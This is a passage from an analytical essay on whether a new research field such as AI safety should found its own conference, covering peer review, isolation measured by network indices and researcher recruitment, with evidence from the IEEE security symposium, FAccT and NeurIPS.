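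As submissions increased, the committee replaced its single round of reviews with three. Reviewers rejected some papers in each round and concentrated on those that remained, and the committee met in person to make the final choice. This gives the remaining papers more attention than they would get if reviewers spread their time evenly. But it lets a few early reviewers reject a paper, which is a risk for work that is hard to understand on a first reading.

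By 2014 the symposium had accepted well under 15% of submissions for many years, and sometimes less than 10%, while other leading security conferences accepted 15% to 20%. Its rate was lower because it held all its talks in one room, one after another, and could accept only as many papers as would fit into three days. Neumann and colleagues wonder whether a good paper's acceptance at such rates is a matter of luck.

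The NeurIPS experiment suggests that committees agree less about which papers to accept when a conference is more selective. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated that at a stricter acceptance rate of 16.0%, one committee would have rejected 63.2% of the papers the other accepted, compared with 50.6% at the actual rate. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers chosen for talks and special mention, the committees would have accepted 29 and 25 papers and agreed on three. If security reviewers disagree about as much as NeurIPS reviewers do, a different committee would have changed well over half of the symposium's programme in those years.

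Specialists may disagree with one another less than reviewers from the wider field do, since they know the subject better. Soneji and colleagues interviewed security reviewers for "Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system" (2022). Interviews can show how specialists think they judge papers, but not how often a second group of specialists would have decided differently.

Even at a dedicated conference, not every reviewer is an expert on every paper. At the 1981 symposium, the cryptographers left after their own session to talk among themselves and missed the panel on operating systems. The organisers put both subjects into one session the following year. A cryptographer reviewing a paper on operating systems would have been almost as much an outsider as someone from another conference.

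### Reviewing across disciplines at FAccT

This problem is worse at FAccT, where a paper may combine a statistical result with a claim about discrimination law. Matching reviewers by topic, as the first organisers did, could give such a paper both a statistician and a lawyer. If the statistician likes the paper but the lawyer thinks it misreads the law, somebody has to decide how much the law matters to that paper, and that person is usually an expert in only one of the two fields.

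FAccT has responded partly by appointing many area chairs. In 2026 it had 126 for 985 submissions, so each handled about eight papers, compared with 13 at NeurIPS in 2025. But FAccT had only about two reviewers for every three submissions, while NeurIPS had nearly one per submission. FAccT's area chairs therefore have more time for each paper, but its reviewers may have less.

FAccT's revision procedure seems especially useful when reviewers come from several disciplines, because a computer scientist could often address a lawyer's objection to a paper within a month. The 2022 survey of FAccT's affiliates found concern about peer review, so topic matching alone had not satisfied everyone.

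### Whether machine learning reviewers prefer benchmark gains

Critics of the main ML conferences say that reviewers reward higher scores on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing methods) and undervalue conceptual work. Safety theory is scarce in the main programmes, but this is weak evidence for the complaint unless we know how many such papers researchers submitted. If reviewers had accepted 27 papers on agent foundations in eight years, for example, the complaint would be unfounded if researchers had submitted 30, but very strong if they had submitted 500.

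Some alignment researchers say that reviewers at existing venues know little about alignment and raise objections that distract from the point. The same researchers concede that many of them never learned to write the kind of paper that machine learning reviewers accept, which takes doctoral students a year or two to learn. A reviewer may therefore reject a conceptual paper because it is badly organised rather than because it is conceptual.

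The reasons area chairs gave in 2021 included differing levels of excitement, real disagreement about a contribution's value, and mistakes that one side missed. These reasons don't show that reviewers simply prefer benchmarks. But excitement could easily favour fashionable subjects, and a reviewer can judge a benchmark gain much faster than an unfamiliar argument. That would disadvantage conceptual papers even if no reviewer disliked them.

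Data from ICLR could test the charge against machine learning reviewers, because the conference publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Huang's data include 17,426 rejections. Researchers could sort these and the acceptances into conceptual papers and papers that mainly report performance, then compare the acceptance rates. Ideally, experts would first rate a sample from each group, since the groups might differ in quality. Until someone does this, the charge is plausible but unproven. Reviewers also aren't responsible for the absence of work that theorists never submit.

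### Whether a small field goes easy on its own

Critics often say that specialists are too kind to their colleagues. The complaints at the security symposium are some evidence of this, and blind reviewing only partly prevents it in a small field. If 0.3% of NeurIPS's reviewers in 2025 had worked on a subject, that would have been about 60 people, many of whom could probably have guessed who wrote a paper from its topic and citations.

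However, favouritism doesn't require low standards, since a committee can reject most submissions and still give its friends a better chance than strangers. The symposium accepted a smaller share of papers than its competitors, but some authors thought its reviewers were partial.

Large conferences have the same problem. In the deceptive bidding at NeurIPS, reviewers in a pool of thousands tried to choose whose papers they judged. In a larger pool, a reviewer is less likely to know the author by chance, but organisers also find it harder to notice when a group has deliberately arranged for this to happen.

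FAccT's acceptance rate doesn't suggest that its reviewers are unusually lenient. In 2024 and 2025 it was close to the rates at the main ML conferences, and the rise in 2026 coincided with the revision procedure. The reviewers whose abstracts ILIAD published also criticised the papers they had approved. Specialists may still accept a weak assumption because everyone they know accepts it, and a committee can be strict about proofs and experiments without asking whether the problem makes sense.

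### Selectivity and quality

A conference's acceptance rate depends on how many people submit and how many papers the organisers have room for, so a low rate doesn't prove that reviewers were careful. If a thousand authors sent hopeless papers to FAccT next year, that would halve its acceptance rate without improving its programme. Judging the reviewing itself requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reviewers.

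Citations are the most convenient measure of a paper's quality, but a poor one in new fields, where a good paper may have few readers. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) re-examined papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014. They concluded that half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective, and that among accepted papers the scores had no relation to later citations.

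*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) gives the correlations from the same experiment as 0.051 for accepted papers and 0.22 for rejected ones, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any relation harder to detect. Even so, the scores were little use for telling a good accepted paper from a very good one, though they were somewhat more useful for comparing rejected papers.

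Nothing comparable exists here for specialist reviewers. More agreement between specialists wouldn't show that they review better, because two committees that share a mistaken assumption can agree and both be wrong. A better test would measure how well each group finds errors. AAAI already uses specialist reviewers for its alignment track and generalists for its main track. With the authors' consent, it could plant known mistakes in a sample of alignment papers, including a faulty proof, an omitted earlier result and a doubtful assumption that most of the field accepts, and send each paper to both groups.

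Specialists would probably notice more of the results that a paper omits, and generalists might question more of its assumptions. If so, a new field would do best with both kinds of reviewer, which it can get through a specialist area chair at a general conference or a few invited outsiders at its own. Arranging this mix takes much less effort than starting a conference, so better reviewing alone is a weak reason to start one, unless no available area chair understands the work.

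## Does a separate conference isolate a field?

Critics of dedicated conferences predict that once a field has its own meeting, its members will stop reading outsiders' work and collaborating with them. Fairness researchers made "avoid being an island" one of their goals in 2019. Hardly anyone has measured whether this isolation happens. The best data are on AI safety and AI ethics researchers, who seldom work together even though they publish largely at the same general conferences.

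### Measuring isolation

One way to measure isolation is to count links, such as citations between papers or papers that two people wrote together. A link between two members of a field is internal, and a link to anyone else is external. Network researchers combine the two counts in the E-I index:

E-I = (external links − internal links) / all links

The index runs from −1, when every link is internal, to +1, when every link is external. If a field's papers contain 100 citations, 80 of them to other papers in the field, the index is (20 − 80)/100 = −0.6.

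That score means little unless it is compared with what chance would produce. Suppose authors picked the papers they cite at random. A group that wrote a tenth of all papers would then cite itself a tenth of the time and score (90 − 10)/100 = +0.8. In general, a group with a share *s* of all papers would score 1 − 2*s*. A score of −0.6 would therefore be far below chance for the group with a tenth of the papers, but close to chance for a group with three quarters of them, whose expected score is −0.5. The tendency to cite and work with one's own group more than chance would predict is called homophily.

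The chance level also changes as a field grows. AI safety's share of papers at the main ML conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, so its score under random citation would have fallen from +0.99 to +0.83. Someone who compared only the raw scores might conclude that safety researchers had become more inward-looking, when there were just more safety papers to cite.

Some homophily is healthy, because papers on the same problem ought to cite one another. Critics of separate conferences need to show that a field became more closed after it left mainstream conferences, or that it is more closed than a similar field that stayed. The published evidence on security and fairness includes neither comparison, so it is only suggestive.

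### The cryptographers who walked out

In the oldest case, from the security symposium, one group isolated itself at a meeting it shared with everyone else. The first symposium, in 1980, brought together designers of secure operating systems and cryptographers such as Adi Shamir and Gus Simmons, but the two groups had little to say to each other. Neumann and colleagues recall that some systems researchers talked about undecidability (the fact that no program can answer certain questions in every case), while some cryptographers presented highly theoretical proofs.

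During a systems session that year, the cryptographers left to talk among themselves. They did it again in 1981, which helped prompt the joint panel of 1982. That panel also covered formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification. Peter Neumann chaired the 1982 programme, and in the 2010 history he and his colleagues still sound surprised that the two groups "were actually together in a single session!"

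The cryptographers nevertheless formed their own organisation, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, and an annual conference in Santa Barbara called Crypto. Neumann and colleagues write that the symposium "perhaps" inspired both. If it did, the shared meeting helped cryptographers find one another and then leave for their own conference.

According to the 2014 retrospective, the deep theory was still at Crypto, but cryptography had recently returned to the symposium, mostly through its applications. The year-by-year account by Neumann and colleagues in the 2010 history suggests that cryptography had never entirely left. It mentions a 1985 paper by Simmons on broadcasting a secret, several papers in the 1990s on checking cryptographic protocols for errors, and two 1995 papers on using such protocols for commerce. The theorists probably left, while people who needed cryptography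 for working systems kept coming.

This separation gives a theorist who attends only Crypto fewer chances to learn which assumptions fail in practice. Dorothy Denning, who had attended the first symposium, said in a 1999 speech that security models and formal methods don't make a system secure, because "systems are hacked outside the models' assumptions". But the theorists of 1980 and 1981 had the chance to learn this in the same building and walked out, so their own conference can't have caused the split, though it may have made it permanent.

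The case also suggests that a problem neither group can solve alone can help bring them back together. Online commerce gave them such a problem, and probably did more to reunite them than the joint panel, which put them in the same room for only one session.

### Security and the rest of science

A field can also drift away from science in general, as well as from its parent field. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, which Herley and van Oorschot presented at the security symposium itself in 2017, reviews ten years of calls to make security research more scientific. Nearly everyone agreed with the calls, but it was largely unclear what "scientific" meant in security, and there was no consensus on what a science of security should look like.

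They then compared security research with the history and philosophy of science. They concluded that security researchers make little use of practices that other sciences agreed on long ago, and that they keep making the same methodological errors.

That is what one might expect from an isolated field after 37 years of separate meetings, but the evidence that isolation caused it is weak. Herley and van Oorschot reviewed the literature selectively and didn't count citations or collaborations. Their argument doesn't depend on where security researchers publish, and researchers who had stayed at general computing conferences might have picked up the same habits. The symposium's reviewers also accepted a paper that criticised their whole field, which a closed community would have been less likely to do.

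### What fairness researchers took with them

Fairness researchers have studied their own conference more closely than security researchers have. Laufer and colleagues read and classified 224 papers that FAccT published from 2018 to 2021. They labelled 61.3% as science or engineering, 29.7% as humanities, social science or arts, and 9.9% as law. (A paper could have several labels.)

They also took every FAccT paper, the papers it cited and the papers that cited it, and used an algorithm to find clusters of papers that cite one another heavily. One of the largest clusters was about fairness in machine learning, and others dealt with bias in computer vision and in language software. The most-cited paper in the fairness cluster came from NeurIPS 2016, so researchers publishing at FAccT were still building on work from the conferences they had left.

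Laufer and colleagues made the map to identify topics, and they don't report what share of FAccT's citations stayed within FAccT. Calculating an E-I index for the conference would require that figure, and a comparison would require the same figure for fairness papers at NeurIPS.

In their survey, some members feared isolation. One respondent worried that the conference would cut off people "concerned with values-oriented work from the main body of the technical community". There was also a complaint about an echo chamber, and one respondent had heard people speak of engineers with "true disdain". Of the 54 people who described their politics, none chose conservative or libertarian. But another respondent complained of never having read a FAccT paper that wasn't in some way about machine learning, which suggests that the conference wasn't isolated from that field. Only 60 of the 918 people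 who received the survey answered it, so it can't show how common any of these views were.

Benthall also thought the first conference had stayed too close to computer science. He saw well-meaning people offering "technical band-aids" for problems that were really social and economic. His example was a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial facial recognition worked worse on women and on people with darker skin. The speakers proudly reported that some of the companies had since improved their software. Some in the audience saw this as a victory, but others found it hard to celebrate more effective surveillance, and Benthall felt the conference glossed over the disagreement.

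He also pointed out that computer scientists had recently proved that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, so choosing between them is a political decision. Other disciplines had long known that fairness is political. Rediscovering what outsiders already know is a classic sign of isolation, but the isolated field here was computer science, and it was isolated before FAccT existed.

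### Whose data the papers used

*WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) looked for a different kind of narrowness, in the people whose data FAccT papers use. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and is psychologists' term for the unusual minority of humanity who take part in most of their studies. The paper reviewed 416 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022 and compared the 128 that used data about people from identifiable countries with an earlier study of CHI, the leading conference on how people interact with computers.

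| People in the data | FAccT, 2018–2022 | CHI, 2016–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Only from Western countries | 84% | 76% |
| Only from non-Western countries | 7% | 18% |
| From both | 9% | 6% |
| Papers analysed | 128 | 1,076 |

In 63% of the FAccT papers, everyone in the data came from the United States. Most papers (70%) used only existing datasets, and three recurred often: American census records on income, American criminal records and German credit files. Two of the three are standard test data in machine learning, so fairness researchers seem to have brought some of this narrowness from that field.

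The evidence for that explanation is limited. Data that authors collected themselves were slightly less Western, but in a sample of this size the difference could be due to chance. FAccT did better than CHI on the other four WEIRD criteria, since its choice of countries was less closely tied to their wealth, schooling and democracy.

Comparing FAccT with CHI can't show much about the effect of separation, because CHI is a specialist conference too. It would be more useful to compare FAccT with the fairness papers at NeurIPS and ICML over the same years. If those papers were just as Western, FAccT's critics couldn't blame the separate conference.

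### Too close to the companies

Critics also complained that FAccT wasn't isolated enough from the technology industry. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) argues that companies used the conference to certify their commitment to ethics, while the people harmed by their products had little part in it. It cites *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that these people were neglected both at FAccT and at AIES, a related conference on AI, ethics and society.

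Their main example is a 2021 FAccT paper about Pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants. Researchers at Northeastern University tested whether the software was fair. Pymetrics paid the university team and let it see source code that companies normally keep secret. In return, the researchers agreed to test only criteria that the company specified. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive.

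Such an arrangement has some merit, since outsiders could hardly have inspected the code without the company's help. But readers can't tell what the researchers would have found if they had chosen their own questions. Young and colleagues compare this with tobacco companies' funding of research on heredity and cancer. Such research could be sound and still draw attention away from smoking.

That case study can't show how many FAccT papers had similar ties, but the conference did have close links with at least one large company. Microsoft sponsored the 2022 meeting and listed 17 accepted papers and nine steering committee members among its contributions (Microsoft, 2022). The organisers tightened their rules on sponsors and company employees the following year.

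If a fairness researcher wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee from another field, an E-I index would count it as an external link, and FAccT would look more open. Young and colleagues would see the same paper as part of the problem. An index of isolation therefore needs a breakdown of where the external links go. Two fields with 40 external links out of 100 would both score −0.2, even if one was linked mainly to companies and the other to courts and civil rights groups.

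### Safety and ethics at the same conferences

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that a shared venue doesn't prevent isolation. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords, then a language model, to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Their "ethics" category covers fairness along with topics such as privacy, misinformation and job losses. They classed papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. The two pure groups had 2,874 and 2,959 papers, and the mixed group had 609.

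They then linked coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. They found that 83.1% of the links joined two people from the same group, which gives an E-I index of −0.66.

Roytburg and Miller report that this is far above chance but don't give the chance level, which can be estimated from their other figures. Of the links that involve a safety author, 73.5% are to another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. All three percentages are consistent if there are only two groups, and safety authors make up about 55% of the ends of links and ethics authors about 45%. Random pairing would then put 0.55² + 0.45², or about half, of the links inside a group, for an index close to 0, so the real network is much more divided than chance would make it.

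By the study's count, 51% of the authors in the network had published on both subjects, yet the percentages allow for only two groups. The calculation seems either to have left these people out or to have assigned each of them to one field. If it left them out, the 83.1% figure ignores most of the people likely to connect the two fields.

Another test counted the steps between authors. Co-authors are one step apart, a co-author's co-author is two steps away, and so on.

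| Pairs of authors connected within | Both in safety | Both in ethics | One in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

If the labels "safety" and "ethics" made no difference, 21.5% of the mixed pairs would be connected within five steps. The actual figure is 16.9%, which indicates a moderate gap. Ethics researchers are so scattered that, within five steps, an ethics author is more likely to be connected to a given safety author than to another ethics author. At seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and pairs from the same group is no longer statistically significant.

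Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics. The figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, so most of this dependence is a feature of the whole network and has little to do with the divide.

### Whether those researchers really shared a venue

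The study's 12 conferences include FAccT, AIES and the IEEE's SaTML, so separate venues could explain part of the divide. These three published 1,461 of the 6,442 papers. Even if all of those were pure ethics papers, just over half of the pure ethics papers would still have appeared at general AI and language conferences. Safety papers appeared there too, so researchers in the two fields had plenty of opportunity to meet.

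Roytburg and Miller don't split their results by venue, although that would be the most useful test. They could recalculate the in-group share using only papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. If it stayed near 83%, FAccT and the other specialist venues would have little to do with the divide. If it fell to, say, 65%, critics of separate conferences would have a much stronger case.

The study measures co-authorship, but researchers can read and cite work by people they would never write a paper with. Any two specialised subjects may also look divided on this measure. Without a similar figure for, say, computer vision and reinforcement learning, it is hard to know whether safety and ethics are unusually divided.

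Researchers who disagree about which problems deserve attention won't necessarily start working together just because they attend the same conference. Some ethics researchers say that talk of human extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI systems already harm. Some engineers reply that calls for justice are too vague to build into a model.

Researchers can split into separate groups even when they agree on the problem. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe two communities that both study what happens inside language models. One grew out of natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The other formed later, largely among people interested in AI safety, and called its work "mechanistic interpretability".

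Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic" in use. The strictest technical sense requires a claim about what causes a model's behaviour, while a looser sense covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also identify a researcher as a member of the newer community, or refer to interpretability research as a whole. They trace this confusion to the divide between the two groups. Their paper is a history and doesn't measure that divide, but interpretability is the largest safety topic at the main ML conferences, so someone could calculate an E-I index for each community from the many papers available.

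### Whether leaving can widen a field

Supporters of dedicated conferences can reply that a new field may lose contact with its parent discipline but gain contact with others. A lawyer has little reason to attend NeurIPS, but several law professors helped to run the first FAccT. Laufer and colleagues found that legal, social science and ethics papers became more common at FAccT between 2018 and 2021. When they asked members how much the conference had exposed them to ideas from other disciplines, the average answer was 3.95 out of 5.

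FAccT has also reached beyond universities through CRAFT, its programme of critical sessions. FAccT describes CRAFT as a way to connect with people in fields such as journalism, art, education and advocacy. One session, on how trade agreements might limit the regulation of AI, included a speaker from the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. A machine learning conference would probably not have held that session in its main programme.

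The reply is persuasive about law and social science, but it also assumes that fairness researchers gave up some contact with machine learning. There is little sign of that in FAccT's first four years, when machine learning still dominated the papers. The conference may have added new connections without losing many old ones. Its programme has grown a great deal since then, and the balance could have shifted either way.

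Disciplines can share a conference without mixing, as the cryptographers showed. Some of FAccT's members wanted separate tracks and reviewers for each kind of expertise, to improve reviews. Another member objected that this would isolate the disciplines from each other inside the conference. Both had a point, because a statistician is the best judge of a statistical method but learns more about law when a lawyer reviews the same paper.

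AI safety's organisers face the same choice. Roytburg and Miller place some hope in IASEAI, whose conference covers both safety and ethics, and suggest joint tracks and review panels with members from both fields. But they note that even IASEAI's call for papers tends to put the two subjects in separate tracks.

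## Which choice brings in more researchers?

A new field can recruit established researchers who change subject, students choosing their first subject, and people from other disciplines, but a venue that attracts one group may not attract the others. A professor of computer vision can risk publishing a strange paper or two, but may never hear of a small conference. A doctoral student has time to learn a new subject but needs publications that employers recognise. A lawyer may not care about a venue's standing in machine learning departments.

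### Established researchers who change subject

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that most of the growth in safety papers has come from people with no detectable tie to a safety organisation or funder. The number of specialists has grown much more slowly than the number of papers. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that full-time technical safety positions increase by 21% a year. At that rate, they would have roughly tripled between 2019 and 2025, while safety papers at the main ML conferences rose from 9 to 744.

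These outside authors may not all be converts to the field's aims. Someone who has spent years fooling image classifiers can start fooling chatbots and become a safety author without changing their mind about anything. They also have a selfish reason to do so. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, other researchers have cited the average safety article 28 times, compared with 16 times for the average AI article. (A few famous papers may account for much of the difference.)

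A tie to a safety organisation is a poor measure of belief. A professor who worries about human extinction but has ordinary government grants counts as an outsider, while a student who took a safety fellowship for the stipend counts as an insider. It would be more useful to measure how many outsiders keep publishing on safety. The data on individual papers are public, so someone could check how many outside authors who published their first safety paper in 2024 had published another by 2026. If most had, the field has gained researchers and not just papers, whatever those researchers believe.

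The researchers who did the count seem to think recruitment is no longer the main problem. They recommend helping people who already work on safety do more relevant and useful research, rather than just adding papers and researchers.

*Are AI ethics conferences different and more diverse* (Acuna and Liang, 2021) offers the closest comparison for judging whether a dedicated conference could have attracted as many people from machine learning. It examined FAccT and AIES from 2018 to 2020 alongside ten large computer science conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML. Only 0.92% of authors at the computer science conferences also published at the ethics conferences, while 25% of authors at the ethics conferences also published at the computer science ones.

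The ethics conferences were too small for the 0.92% to be much higher, so the low figure doesn't show that they failed to recruit. If the same people make up 25% of the ethics authors and 0.92% of the computer science authors, there must be about 3.7% as many ethics authors as computer science authors. Even if every ethics author had also published at the computer science conferences, the figure would have been only 3.7%. The 25% is more informative, and suggests that a dedicated conference can attract some established computer scientists, although a few of them may have published at FAccT first and at the computer science conferences later.

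The main ML conferences still look like the better choice for a field that wants to attract thousands of machine learning researchers. A researcher can try a safety problem there with little career risk, because the paper counts as much as one on their usual topic.

### Students and career credit

Students have the most to lose from an unfamiliar venue. In security they no longer face much of a dilemma, since Neumann and colleagues put the symposium's influence with tenure committees alongside that of top systems conferences such as the ACM Symposium on Operating Systems Principles. A student can therefore address specialists and impress a committee with the same paper. (The founders' choice of the word "symposium" turned out to be lucky as well. In 2013 the US Navy barred its staff from attending any meeting with "conference" in its name.)

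A student in a younger field can't count on this. CORE, one of the rankings that evaluators use, considers only conferences with at least ten full research papers a year. The first ILIAD proceedings had nine. FAccT had 17 in its first year, enough to be considered.

Small conferences can also lose a good rank. In its 2026 rankings, CORE moved ITP, a conference on formalisation (writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check), from A to B. CPP, the other formalisation conference, entered the list at B. Srinivas (2026), in *Core Rankings 2026*, points out that these are the only two conferences dedicated to formalisation, and that ranks affect young researchers' careers, travel money and grant applications. A student in the field can't avoid the B by choosing a different specialist conference. Gigante (2026), in *Conference Rankings, Transparency, and Community*, reports the same downgrade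 for FoSSaCS, a conference in theoretical computer science.

Part of the risk of founding a conference is administrative, because a new field needs volunteers to defend the conference's rank as well as to review its papers. CORE selected 34 conferences for compulsory review in the 2026 round. Six didn't send in a submission, and CORE moved four of them from A to B on limited data.

Rankings can lag behind for large conferences too. Minutes from Julkaisufoorumi (2026), which rates publication venues in Finland, include a complaint that it was "a huge injustice" for ICLR to be at level 1 rather than at level 3 with NeurIPS and ICML. In 2024, users of CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by their papers in selective venues, were still asking it to include AISTATS, an established conference on AI and statistics. Departments pay attention to the site. Washington State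 University's *CS Publication Venues*, a list of acceptable venues for its computer scientists, puts an asterisk next to the conferences that CSRankings counts.

FAccT's value to a student probably depends on which departments they apply to. The UT Austin School of Information's *iSchool researchers bring open source AI fairness and accountability* (2026) calls it the leading interdisciplinary venue on the social impacts of algorithms, and features work by a first-year doctoral student. The Oxford Internet Institute's *OII researchers head to FAccT 2026* (2026) promotes a paper led by a doctoral student who interviewed 29 fact-checkers about generative AI. Universities publicise many things, so this is only weak evidence about hiring. But a student who wants a job at a school like these may gain as much from FAccT as from NeurIPS. That is unlikely for a student applying to machine learning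 departments.

Nobody seems to have measured how hiring committees compare papers from separate conferences with papers from mainstream ones. A fairly cheap experiment could test this by asking committee members to rate invented CVs that differ only in where the candidate published.

Workshop papers count for less than papers at either kind of conference. Julkaisufoorumi puts the workshops of one IEEE conference on pervasive computing at level 1 and the conference itself at level 2, even though those workshops publish proceedings. NeurIPS workshops don't. In 2024, CSRankings users also asked for workshop papers from the top computer vision conferences to be counted. A student who wants a job in machine learning will usually do best to present work at a workshop and then publish it in the main programme of a mainstream conference. The organisers of a dedicated archival conference have to persuade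 that student to give up the main-programme paper.

### Whether meetings create collaborators

Students also need to meet people they can work with. The best evidence on whether conferences help them do so comes from biology. In *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, Chai and Freeman (2019) studied 1,254 scientists who attended 15 Gordon Research Conferences between 1992 and 1995. These are week-long meetings at remote sites, usually of 80 to 150 people, with a single series of talks and scheduled informal activities in the afternoons.

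Chai and Freeman matched attendees with scientists who didn't attend but had similar interests and publication records. They compared the papers each group wrote with attendees in the five years before and after each meeting.

People often go to a conference because they already want collaborators, and they might have found them anyway, which makes the effect of attending hard to measure. Chai and Freeman therefore predicted each person's attendance from their experience, their distance from the venue and how closely they resembled a typical attendee. They used this prediction in place of actual attendance to estimate the effect.

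| Group | Estimated effect of attending |
|---|---|
| Had never written with another attendee | 9.4% more collaborations with attendees |
| Had already written with another attendee | 19.5% more collaborations with attendees |
| Everyone, counting collaborations with anybody | 2.1% more, which could be chance |

So attending changed whom people worked with more than how much they collaborated. That is useful for getting members of a new field to work together on its problems. In a separate comparison among attendees, those within ten years of their first publication were 64.4% more likely than senior scientists to form collaborations with other attendees. But senior scientists were more likely to attend.

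The 9.4% estimate for people with no earlier ties depends heavily on the correction for their reasons for attending. Without it, the estimated effect would have been more than tenfold. The correction assumes that experience and distance affect these collaborations only through attendance, which is doubtful because experienced scientists have more contacts whether or not they go to a particular meeting. The figure for junior researchers doesn't rely on this correction, but it doesn't show what they would have done if they hadn't attended.

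Everyone at a Gordon conference also had to apply with an abstract on its topic. The study therefore shows that meetings can connect people already interested in a subject, but it can't show that they attract anyone new. Chai and Freeman warn that their results may hold only for small, specialised events. The first ILIAD, with about 120 people, was small enough for the results to apply, but NeurIPS is far too big, and so by now is FAccT.

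Organisers of larger events may be able to get some of the same benefit by deciding who meets whom. Otherwise, a shy student can spend two hours at a NeurIPS poster session without speaking to anybody. Northwestern Engineering's *Are Conferences Worth the Time and Money?* (2022) describes a study of Scialogs, a series of conferences meant to start collaborations. The study linked contact in assigned sessions to new collaborations, both online and in person.

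Repeated contact seems to help too. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* (Tham, 2018) looked at scientists who served together on panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health. They cited each other more for up to ten years afterwards, and the effect grew with the number of times they met. This is a point in favour of an annual event over workshops whose organisers must reapply each year. But the event could be a small meeting beside NeurIPS, so neither study gives a field much reason to found a large conference with its own proceedings.

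### People from other disciplines

Dedicated conferences have recruited best from other disciplines. FAccT's 2026 call invites legal, philosophical and sociological research on the same terms as algorithmic research. Acuna and Liang compared researchers who had published at FAccT and AIES with those who had published at the ten computer science conferences.

| 2018–2020 | FAccT and AIES | Ten computer science conferences |
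|---|---|---|
| Papers | 381 | 14,179 |
| Authors whose main field was computer science or AI | 70% | 88% |
| Diversity of fields (entropy) | 1.88 | 1.38 |
| Authors estimated to be men | 67.6% | 78.8% |
| Authors estimated to be white | 52% | 37.2% |
| Authors estimated to be Black | 3.4% | 2.7% |

Entropy measures how evenly authors are spread across fields:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of authors whose main field is *i*. H would be 0 if everyone came from one field and ln *n* if they were spread evenly over *n* fields. A score of 1.88 therefore corresponds to about the same diversity as six or seven equally common fields, and 1.38 to about the same as four. This assumes natural logarithms, which fit the published shares. The ethics conferences also became more diverse relative to the others between 2018 and 2020.

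The difference is real but smaller than the founders hoped. Seven in ten authors came from computer science or AI. Economics, psychology and sociology supplied about 1% each, and law wasn't among the ten most common fields, even though law professors had chaired many of the first conference's committees. The database also treats subjects such as "mathematical optimization" and "algorithm" as separate fields, so part of the measured diversity is among technical researchers.

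Acuna and Liang had expected that conferences about bias might better represent the groups it affects. The ethics conferences had a smaller share of men than the computer science conferences, but a larger share of white authors and about the same share of Black authors. These shares are rough at best, because a language model inferred gender and race from names. Much of the gap in white authorship may also come from geography, since 19% of authors at the computer science conferences were in China, compared with almost none at the ethics conferences. If none of the authors in China were white, excluding them would raise the white share at the computer science conferences to about 46%.

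The smaller share of men also does not prove that a separate venue attracts women. Cheong, Leins and Coghlan (2021), in *Computer Science Communities*, examined about 20,000 publication records and found preliminary evidence that women's share varies between areas of computing. Fairness research might attract more women than machine learning does, regardless of where its researchers meet. Comparing women's share of fairness-paper authors at FAccT and at NeurIPS would separate the effect of the subject from that of the venue.

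The venue probably does matter, though, for attracting researchers from outside computing. The abstract-only option, the law and social science tracks, and reviewers from those fields gave them practical reasons to come, and the main ML conferences offer nothing equivalent. If AI safety researchers want lawyers and political scientists to join them, more workshops at ICML are unlikely to bring them in.

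### Does a shared identity keep people or put them off?

Supporters of dedicated events also say the events give members an identity that makes them more likely to stay. Critics reply that a strong identity puts off people who don't share it. Both can be true, so the answer depends on which effect is larger.

If a field gains *R* newcomers a year and loses a share *d* of its members each year, its size will settle at *R*/*d*. As an invented example, if workshops at NeurIPS bring in 100 people a year and half the members leave each year, the field will settle at 200 members. A dedicated conference that deters half of those newcomers but cuts the yearly loss to 20% of members would produce a field of 250. If the loss fell only to 30%, the field would have about 167 members, and the workshops would have been the better choice. A conference can therefore deter many newcomers and still leave the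 field larger, provided that it greatly improves retention.

There is some evidence that separate conferences deter researchers. One member of FAccT complained of disdain for engineers, and Roytburg and Miller trace part of the distance between safety and ethics researchers to their separate institutional homes. A conference with its own identity can also fail people who share the field's aims. For *Blooming in Muddy Waters*, which FAccT helped fund, Tafesse, Young and colleagues spent a year studying the experiences of Black, Indigenous and other attendees of color at three AI ethics conferences. The report describes tokenism at these meetings, and scholars from these groups remained underrepresented there even though they had done much to set the field's agenda.

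AI safety complicates the critics' argument because it already has a strong identity. Many people first meet the field through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good and has long treated AI as a main cause. Some organisers want separate safety conferences so that people who don't identify with the movement can take part. A dedicated conference would put off some machine learning researchers who might have dropped in on a workshop at NeurIPS, but it could be more welcoming than an effective altruism conference. Its effect on recruitment therefore depends partly on which of these events it replaces.

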